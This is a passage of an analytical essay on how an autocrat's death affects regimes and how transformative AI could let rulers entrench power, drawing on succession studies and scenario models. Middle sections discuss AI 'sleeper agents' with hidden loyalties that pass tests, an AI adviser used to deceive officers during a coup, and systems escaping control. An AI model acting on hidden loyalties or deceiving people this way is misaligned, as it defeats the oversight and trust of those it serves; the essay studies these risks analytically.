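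J was 1.00 for 22 democratic leaders and 1.62 for 29 autocrats. A value as high as 1.62 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths had caused it.

J also shows how much difference a ruler makes. If the quality of one ruler tells us nothing about the next, then

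J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

where T is the number of years averaged on each side of the death, σ is the usual spread of annual growth, and θ is the extra growth under a ruler one standard deviation better than average. With T = 5 and σ = 6 percentage points, θ is 6 × √(0.62/5), or 2.1 percentage points a year. Over twenty years, that would make a country about 50% richer than it would otherwise have been.

On average, growth rose by 0.4 percentage points after an autocrat died, too little to distinguish from zero. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, but other countries lost rulers who had been good for growth. If successions stopped, autocracies might be no poorer on average, but a country with a disastrous ruler would lose its best chance of getting an ordinary one.

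Jones and Olken found a strong effect among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and could not detect one among fifteen who ruled with them. That suggests Xi's death would matter less than the death of a ruler with no party behind him. But fifteen deaths are too few to rule out an effect, and one of the study's fullest examples of such an effect is China after Mao, where the same party stayed in charge.

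Inflation, as well as growth, changed after autocrats died. There was no clear change in trade or in the amount of armed conflict, and the evidence on government spending was mixed.

### Assassins who missed

In November 1939, a bomb went off in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. Countries where people try to kill the ruler are unusual, but whether an attempt succeeds is largely a matter of chance, which makes it possible to study what an autocrat's death does to political institutions.

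*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after its autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and on average the change lasted.

That is a large effect, given how rarely democracy follows a ruler's natural death. One possible reason is that an old ruler's colleagues have had years to prepare for his death, while a murder may take them by surprise. Some of the difference may also come from failed attempts, because a ruler who survives one often cracks down. Killing a ruler doesn't guarantee any political opening, as Iran's eight-day succession in 2026 showed.

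### Repression often eases

Countries seldom become democracies after an old, long-serving autocrat leaves power, whether he dies or leaves some other way. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that 24% of countries were democracies within a year of the departure of a ruler who had held power for at least twenty years. The figure was 8% for personalist rulers aged 65 or over, and 48% for rulers who had governed for less than twenty years.

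But repression tends to ease in the five years after a ruler leaves, and it eases most after long-serving personalist rulers.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer a less hopeful explanation, that the easing of repression after a ruler's death may only be a return to normal. Repression usually rises towards the end of a long rule, because an ageing autocrat has few other ways left to stay in power, and it rises most under those who die in office. People would still lose something if the easing stopped happening, because an AI that copied the last years of a ruler's government would preserve it at its most repressive.

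A 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary gives another reason why regimes soften. A dominant ruler surrounds himself with people who can't rival him, so his successor is usually less able. Followers who put up with hardship for the old leader won't do the same for a colourless new one. In that case the regime softens because it is weak, and an AI that made the successor stronger would remove that weakness.

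Larger political changes can take longer than five years. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman, 2014) lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000 in 1990 prices, a level that China and Russia have both passed. In the decade after these dictators left office, 16 of the countries became more democratic. The average rise was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale of democracy, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

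Most of these men did not die in office. Four who did were Franco, whose country's score rose by 17 points, Leonid Brezhnev (7 points), Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan (10) and Hafez al-Assad of Syria (2). The cases are also not fully independent, because four of the 21 countries belonged to the Soviet bloc, which opened up almost all at once.

Treisman argues that development builds pressure for reform, but little changes until the ruler leaves. Autocrats who favour reform tend either to democratise their countries or to lose power fairly quickly, so those who last for decades are seldom reformers. Their successors have not yet been filtered in this way and are more likely to allow change. An AI trained on a ruler with 25 years in office would therefore preserve the views of a man who had lasted partly because he resisted reform.

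### Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within the month, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to a party congress. Leonid Brezhnev later reversed some of this liberalisation, but mass terror on Stalin's scale never returned.

Beria, Stalin's former security chief, proposed the amnesty. This fits poorly with Caplan's theory about opportunists replacing true believers, because no new generation had taken over in 1953. Much of the terror apparently depended on Stalin himself, since the men who ended it had helped carry it out and had feared becoming its next victims.

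Mao died on 9 September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his widow and her closest allies. His chosen heir, Hua Guofeng, tried to preserve his policies. In February 1977 the main party newspapers promised to uphold all of Mao's decisions and follow all his instructions. Deng Xiaoping and his allies replied that policies should be judged by their results, and by the end of 1978 Deng had become the most powerful man in the country. According to Jones and Olken, China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

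Hua's promise to govern by a dead ruler's instructions lasted less than two years. An AI model of Mao might not have saved it. The model would have given Hua an authoritative answer to each new proposal, and its answer on family farming, which Mao had fought for years, would have been no. But Deng had the support of senior generals and officials who wanted a change, and they could have ignored the model as easily as they ignored the newspapers.

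North Korea has had two successions without a comparable change of course. Kim Jong Il took over when his father, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, and Kim Jong Un took over when Kim Jong Il, his father, died in 2011. Speculation about big changes after the second death prompted Frantz and Kendall-Taylor to study how rulers' deaths affect their regimes, one of them told VOA Learning English. Kim Jong Un kept the prison camps and the nuclear weapons programme, and in 2013 he had his uncle executed. Since 1998 the constitution has honoured Kim Il Sung as the country's eternal president.

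One likely reason for the difference is where each successor's authority came from. Khrushchev and Deng could gain supporters by criticising the mistakes of Stalin and Mao. Kim Jong Un rules because of who his father and grandfather were, so rejecting them would weaken his own claim to power.

Sons who inherit power don't always keep their fathers' policies, though. Chiang Ching-kuo ended martial law in Taiwan twelve years after he succeeded his father, Chiang Kai-shek. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad began by releasing political prisoners and loosening controls on the press, but powerful men from his father's regime blocked much of the reform, according to *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*. Elites can therefore sometimes preserve a dead ruler's policies even when his successor wants to change them. China's elites failed to preserve Mao's policies in 1978, but AI could make it easier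 for a regime to keep a dead ruler's policies in place.

### Opponents who wait for the ruler to die

The prospect of a ruler's death can also affect politics while he is alive. In a democracy, the losing side accepts defeat partly because it may win next time. *Alternation through Death* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2018) argues that an autocrat's old age has a similar effect, because opponents who expect him to die soon would rather wait than risk a war. In data on 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, violent rebellion was less likely under older autocrats, while a leader's age made no difference in democracies.

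Magni Berton and Panel's *Elderhood and compliance* (2014), a working paper from the same project, breaks the result down by type of regime. It counts conflicts over who governs that killed at least 25 people, and leaves out separatist wars. Age mattered only in autocracies with no ruling party, military junta or royal family to arrange a succession. In those regimes, each extra year of age cut the odds of a new conflict by 3% to 5%. An 80-year-old ruler was about a quarter as likely to face one as a 30-year-old. The result held when the analysis allowed for how long the ruler had been in office and for lasting differences between countries.

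However, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that the risk of a coup or revolution rises with a ruler's age. The two findings may be consistent if insiders and outsiders respond differently to an ageing ruler. A general who depends on an ailing president has to secure his future before the president dies, while a rebel can wait for him to die.

The waiting argument assumes that a ruler's death will change something. Magni Berton and Panel expected the argument to fail in monarchies, where the king's opponents know that another member of his family will succeed him. Their sample included only six conflicts in monarchies, too few to test this properly. Opponents who expected AI to carry on a ruler's policies after his death would be in much the same position.

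Opponents of an old ruler might decide to wait for his death instead of rebelling. Suppose an opposition movement looks twenty years ahead, expects the 80-year-old president to live for another seven, and sees a 50% chance that his successor will be tolerable. Waiting then gives them an average of 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 tolerable years. A rebellion with a 25% chance of immediate success gives them an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5, and they might be killed, so they wait.

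Now suppose the opponents learn that an AI will enforce the president's wishes after he dies, and the chance of a tolerable change falls to 10%. Waiting is now worth only 1.3 years, so rebellion looks better unless the AI also helps the police enough to cut a rebellion's chance of success below 6.5%. If the system is not ready yet, the opponents also have a reason to act before it is.

A ruler who prepares an AI to succeed him may therefore make his own last years more dangerous. If he keeps the project secret, his ministers and generals will not know that they are supposed to obey the AI. Rulers with strong parties have less to worry about, since their age made no difference to the risk of rebellion.

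### How much the order still matters

The history of rulers' natural deaths strongly supports R3, the claim that most regimes survive a ruler's death without help from AI. It also fits R1 and R2, the claims that elites usually have reason to agree on a successor and are usually able to. R1 and R2 are least reliable in personalist regimes, but about four in five of those regimes still survived.

The next step in the argument, that the surviving regime will still be in power when AI arrives, is weaker. By the rough calculation above, a regime whose ruler dies ten years before AI arrives has a 64% chance of lasting until then. Most of the 36% risk that it loses power would exist even if the ruler had lived.

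R4, the claim that the regime's survival matters more than the ruler's own policies, is much harder to accept. It would treat the release of 1.2 million Soviet prisoners in 1953, after Stalin's death, as a minor matter. On this record, whether a ruler leaves before or after transformative AI matters little only if we care solely about whether the country soon becomes democratic.

How much change an AI would prevent by continuing a dead ruler's policies also depends on the country. North Korea has already passed power from father to son with little change of course, so an AI might add little there. Putin has ruled for a long time, governs personally and has made Russia much more repressive, and repression has usually eased most after the deaths of rulers like him. An AI that preserved his policies would probably prevent more change than one that preserved Kim Jong Un's.

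## How the order of events changes the risk of entrenchment

Entrenchment means a hold on power so secure that ordinary causes of change, including the ruler's death, no longer end it. The order of events affects who is in charge of a country when transformative AI arrives and how many people he still needs to stay in power. Whether AI makes entrenchment possible there depends partly on both.

### If the ruler dies before AI is ready

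If an autocrat dies before transformative AI arrives, the country has a chance to change course before AI can prevent it. Repression often eases after long-serving personalist rulers leave, and a milder successor might then decide how the state uses AI.

The trouble is that he will probably be much younger, and so more likely to be around when AI arrives and for long afterwards. Take an incumbent of 80 and a successor of 55. On the mortality curve behind the table of thirteen rulers, their annual risks of dying are 6.4% and 0.6%. The number of years each can expect to rule after AI arrives is

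E = ∫ S(t) e^(−ct) dt, from t = T onwards

where T is the number of years until the AI arrives, S(t) is the chance of surviving t years, and c is the annual risk of losing power in some other way. A man who has already gone by year T counts as zero.

| Expected years in power after AI arrives | AI in 5 years | AI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent of 80, natural death only | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Successor of 55, natural death only | 20.3 | 15.7 |
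| Incumbent, with other exits at 3.6% a year | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Successor, with other exits at 3.6% a year | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Successor, with other exits at 10% a year | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The last row makes harsh assumptions about the successor's survival, because rivals often challenge a new leader early. Even so, if transformative AI arrives in five years, he is about as likely as the ageing leader to be in office then (58% against 55%), and if he is, he has far longer left.

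Iran has just made a change of this kind, from an 86-year-old to his 56-year-old son, Mojtaba Khamenei. On the same curve, the father could expect to live about five and a half more years, and a healthy man of the son's age could expect more than 23. That figure is too high for Mojtaba, who is wounded and has enemies.

Extra years in power could also help a leader secure even more. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years at first, but use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government, but a 55-year-old running one country would also have time for several rounds, while an 80-year-old may not live through the first. The 55-year-old could start with today's surveillance, then move on to an automated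 guard, and not need anything better until he was 75.

However, the table makes keeping the old ruler look safer than it is, because he will have a successor too. He has only about a 34% chance of living another ten years, so if AI is ten years away, somebody else will probably be ruling when it arrives. That person could even be younger at that point than a successor who takes over now. A man who takes over today at 55 will be 65 in ten years, while one who takes over at 55 nine years from now will be 56. So the old ruler's early death mostly means that a younger ruler takes over sooner. It raises the risk of entrenchment only if the old ruler would have lived until AI arrived and then done less than his successor to entrench himself with it.

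Whether an ageing autocrat would entrench his rule less than a younger successor depends on what the AI can do. If it only helps a living ruler watch his generals, the older man's age protects the country, since he has few years left to use it. If it can carry out his testament after he dies, his age no longer protects anyone, and it matters more which of the two men is harsher. The argument that a younger successor is more dangerous is therefore quite strong for surveillance software but weak for a digital testament. With a digital testament, an early succession looks safer, because a new man has at least some chance of wanting something different.

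### If he dies while rivals are competing for the AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could take over a state using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the danger exists in autocracies as well as democracies, though they wrote their remedies for democracies. The paper covers seizures of power rather than succession, so applying its three risk factors to a dictator's death, as the next few paragraphs do, is an inference.

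A ruler has to earn the loyalty of human soldiers and can lose it, but engineers could build an AI workforce to be loyal to a single person. *Law-Following AI* warns that such "AI henchmen" may carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials would.

The ruler's death then raises the question of whom the AI system obeys. If it obeys him personally, either nobody can command it after he dies or it keeps carrying out his last orders. If it obeys whoever holds his office, every claimant will try to get it to recognise him as the holder. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when the authorities disagree about what is legal, and they have no easy answer.

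This problem would be acute in China, because the party has no automatic replacement for its general secretary. In Russia, a president only partly recovered from a stroke and a prime minister who believed he was acting president could both give orders to the army's AI systems. An engineer authorized to change the rule for deciding whose orders the systems follow might have more influence during the dispute than most of the cabinet.

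An AI with a hidden loyalty could pass every test and still serve someone other than its official master. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. An AI with a hidden loyalty that helps to build the next generation could pass the loyalty on. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI project is the person most likely to plant one, but they also mention government officials and foreign adversaries.

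A living autocrat can order rival agencies to inspect each other's AI systems. In the weeks after his death, nobody may have the authority to do that, which makes it a good time for someone to use systems secretly built to obey them. Suspicion alone could also do a lot of harm, because a general who thinks the security chief might secretly control the capital's drones has a reason to act first, even if he is wrong.

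**Exclusive access.** A few people may keep the best AI for themselves. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so in one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, plotters hack the system that advises the whole army and use it to tell every officer that the coup already has broad support.

Suppose a hundred colonels each value backing the winner at 10, backing the loser at 0 and staying in barracks at 6. Each joins the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If a trusted adviser tells them all that the chance is 70%, they all join, and the coup probably succeeds even if the figure was made up.

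The longer-term danger is that AI could free the winner of a succession struggle from the people who helped him win. Normally he continues to depend on them. In 1957 Marshal Zhukov sent military aircraft to bring Khrushchev's supporters to Moscow for a vote that saved Khrushchev's job. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later but still depended on the rest of the party elite, who removed him in 1964. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace even his loyal supporters. Nobody would then be able to remove him the way the party elite removed Khrushchev.

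Rivalry can also protect a country from entrenchment. During a power struggle, no contender knows who will win, and each has reason to fear losing to a rival with an obedient army of machines. They might therefore agree that no one person may command enough automated units to take the capital, or that large operations need several signatures. A contender with the best surveillance system may also become the others' first target. After Stalin died, Beria's control of the security police frightened his colleagues into uniting to arrest him, and in 1954 they put a reorganised service, the KGB, under firmer party control.

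#### Would the AI work in a crisis?

There is good reason to doubt that AI will help autocrats entrench themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces an abstract describing a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Frightened people hide what they think, so the more a state represses them, the less its AI can learn from what they write. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, the AI became less accurate as repression rose, and even less accurate in crises, when people suddenly said what they meant.

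A second difficulty is that somebody still has to act on the output, and the regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Jie Lian calls this the "last-mile problem" in an October 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy.

The first difficulty, false alarms, is less serious in a succession, where the people to watch are few and already known. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that false alarms will swamp any search for rare threats in a large population. Suppose instead that a system with 99% accuracy watches only the 200 people who matter in a disputed succession, ten of whom are plotting. It would flag about twelve people, ten of them correctly. Accuracy of 99% is unrealistic for experienced politicians who know they are being watched. At 80%, the system would catch eight plotters and flag 38 innocent people, which would still be useful to someone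 willing to harm the innocent.

The second difficulty is much harder to get around, and I expect it to determine how dangerous this order of events is. As long as humans do the arresting and shooting, AI improves eavesdropping during a contested succession but otherwise changes little. The succession becomes a new kind of problem when enough of the force in the capital is automated and nobody has settled who commands it.

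### If the state already relies on AI

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that autocracies are limited today because they need humans to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a leader with loyal automated forces and a loyal automated bureaucracy can manage with far fewer supporters.

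A simple model shows how quickly commanders could lose their leverage over a ruler. In it, ten commanders each control a tenth of the force in the capital, and the ruler needs 60% of that force to stay in power. If five commanders desert, he falls. Once machines loyal to him make up half the force, each commander controls only 5%, and nine have to desert to bring him down. Once the machines make up 60%, he stays in power even if all ten desert.

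Iran shows how far regimes still are from doing without human enforcers. Its street cameras did not stop enormous protests in January 2026, and Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have passed 30,000. People a regime depends on tend to have a say in who leads it, and two months after the protests the Revolutionary Guards reportedly got the supreme leader they wanted.

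The heir would also lose his power to threaten the ruler, since his followers would be no use to him if the machines didn't obey them. The ruler could then name an heir openly, years in advance, and have the automated police enforce certain instructions after the heir took over, so that he couldn't change very much. MacAskill offers an extreme version, in which Stalin trains an AI to imitate him closely and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. None of the copies would denounce Stalin after his death, as Khrushchev did.

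This order could have some benefits, though mostly for how the regime governs, not whether it ends. A ruler who doesn't fear his heir has less reason to purge, and may also have less reason to persecute the opposition. Kaire (2026) explains in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that dictators sometimes repress outsiders to reassure powerful insiders, as Mexico's presidents did when economic reforms worried their party's elite. A ruler with weak elites doesn't need to do this.

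AI could make it easier for a tired autocrat to leave power. Other rulers learned from Nazarbayev's fate in Kazakhstan that promises to a retired president are unreliable. If AI makes binding commitments possible, it might enforce an amnesty that no successor could cancel. But the autocrat would probably want AI to protect his policies as well.

#### Why he might refuse to build it

An AI system that could replace an autocrat's generals in governing might also be able to replace the autocrat. *Algorithmic A-Legality* adds that automation could leave regimes with many redundant and angry citizens while the systems escape control. Officials could take the blame, but punishing them would not fix the systems.

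The ruler has to compare this danger with the risk he already faces from people. If coups and revolts threaten him with a 3.6% risk each year, he has a 69% chance of avoiding them for ten years. If AI cuts that risk by two-thirds, the chance rises to 89%. Using the AI makes him safer overall as long as the chance that it turns on him, or that somebody turns it on him, is below about 22% over the decade. For a ruler whose annual risk is only 0.5%, that threshold falls to about 3%.

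So a secure old ruler has good reason to refuse an AI system he doesn't trust, but a frightened one has good reason to accept it anyway. This is also worrying for the first two orders of events, because few autocrats are as frightened as a new successor.

Citizens might also have useful AI. In Truex's interview, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects activists to use the same technology to fight back, and her colleague Jennifer Pan sees no reason to assume that it favours either side. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the idea that AI helps only autocracies. This is a reasonable objection to claims about surveillance and propaganda, but a much weaker one to claims about automated armies, because activists don't have them.

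### Who would hurry and who would resist

An ageing ruler who wants a digital testament, an AI system that carries out his wishes after his death, has to finish it before he dies. If it takes eight years to prepare, an 80-year-old has a 46% chance of living to see it finished. If he can cut that to five years by skipping tests, his chance rises to 66%, a gain of 20 percentage points. The same shortcut would gain 14 points for a 73-year-old and only three for a 55-year-old. The oldest rulers therefore have the strongest reason to skip tests, and would be the most likely to leave behind a system that does something they never intended.

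That assumes he cares what happens after his death, and many rulers may not, beyond wanting their families safe and rich. MacAskill points out that rulers wouldn't need to care about this if they lived longer. If AI-driven medicine lets a ruler expect decades more in office, self-interest alone is enough to make him secure his position.

The ruler's generals and ministers should see the danger, but resisting early is difficult. In the model with ten commanders, five deserters can still bring the ruler down after the first tenth of the force is automated. It takes six once 20% is automated, and seven at 40%. No single purchase looks serious enough to justify a coup, and by the time the trend is obvious, nearly all the commanders would have to desert. Each commander can also gain by being the first to support the programme.

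The ruler can weaken the established elite further by promoting different people. Kaire notes that one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission overseeing Chinese science and technology, and that the state favours AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining independent entrepreneurs. People who grow rich this way depend on Xi and could become an alternative elite, though Kaire says it is too early to know how far this goes. They could also become a problem for Xi, since they would understand AI better than he does.

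Open opposition is risky, so officials who dislike the system are more likely to undermine it quietly. They can leave records incomplete, report what their superiors want to hear, or use the system for their own purposes. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. A ruler who relied on such a system would depend on whoever could operate it.

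Foreign governments, like opponents at home, have less reason to wait for a dictator to die if an AI will continue his policies. They might restrict his access to chips, sabotage his data centres or back a rival before the AI is ready. 80,000 Hours considers a dictator's chance of lasting entrenchment low, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

But that estimate is about a regime that dominates much of the world. Few countries would take large risks to stop a dictator from entrenching himself in Cameroon, and some would sell him the equipment to do it. Russia and China have nuclear weapons, so other countries are much more likely to use chip controls and sabotage against them than military force. Foreign pressure could also backfire, since a government that fears attack has a good excuse to deploy military AI before testing it properly.

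### No known attempt so far

There is no public evidence that any autocrat has prepared an AI to carry on his rule after his death. Xi's control over the AI sector could one day serve that purpose, but it also has obvious economic and military uses, so it is little evidence of his plans for succession.

The nearest real case is Iran, where the regime's supporters used AI to make up for their leader's absence from public view. Ynetnews' *'The AI leader'* reports that in March 2026 a huge banner in Tehran's Revolution Square showed an AI-generated Mojtaba Khamenei beside Revolutionary Guards commanders. NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports* reports that a BBC journalist traced the portrait on Khamenei's new social media account to an old rally photograph, from which somebody had removed the crowd with Google's AI tools.

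This was propaganda on behalf of a living man, and the AI made no decisions. Some Iranians called him the "AI supreme leader", and Tehran Bureau's *How propaganda, religious symbolism, and narrative revision are being used to legitimize* reports that many mocked the pictures, but the government kept working. Fake images can evidently cover for an absent ruler for a while, provided that the security forces go along with it.

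### Signs of which order a country is heading for

Announcements are poor evidence of which order of events is unfolding. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which regimes exaggerate their AI surveillance because people who believe the claims will censor themselves. A new ministry of AI or a boastful summit speech is equally consistent with all three orders. Better evidence is what the ruler gives up, whom he dismisses and who controls the weapons.

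| Sign | Order it suggests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A man in his fifties joins the top leadership with a clear path to the succession | Before | The ruler is relying on a human heir |
| The ruler disappears without explanation, or passes powers to a deputy, while officials use AI only for paperwork | Before | His health is failing faster than the state is automating |
| The army, police and ruling party build separate AI systems and refuse to share data | During | Each is preparing for a time when the others may be enemies |
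| The ruler keeps replacing the people who run his AI systems | During | They have become powerful enough to frighten him |
| A decree settles whose orders automated forces obey if the ruler dies or falls ill | During, moving towards after | The state expects the question to matter |
| A guard force with many drones and few soldiers reports directly to the ruler | After | He needs fewer commanders to hold the capital |
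| The ruler names a strong heir, then goes on dismissing generals without having to reward others | After | Neither the heir nor the elite can threaten him |
| Decrees continue during a long absence, and officials obey a model's rulings on them | After | The ruler may be rehearsing his own death |

Several of these signs could have innocent explanations. Agencies in many countries hoard data, and armies buy drones for wars with other countries. The guard force would be the easiest to check from outside, since satellites can photograph barracks and depots. They can't show whose orders the drones follow, though.

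A public clash between the system's advice and a powerful man would be more revealing. If the system flags a popular general, the ruler dismisses him on its advice and his troops stay in their barracks, the state has begun to rely on the system. It has not if the ruler keeps the general and fires the system's engineers instead.
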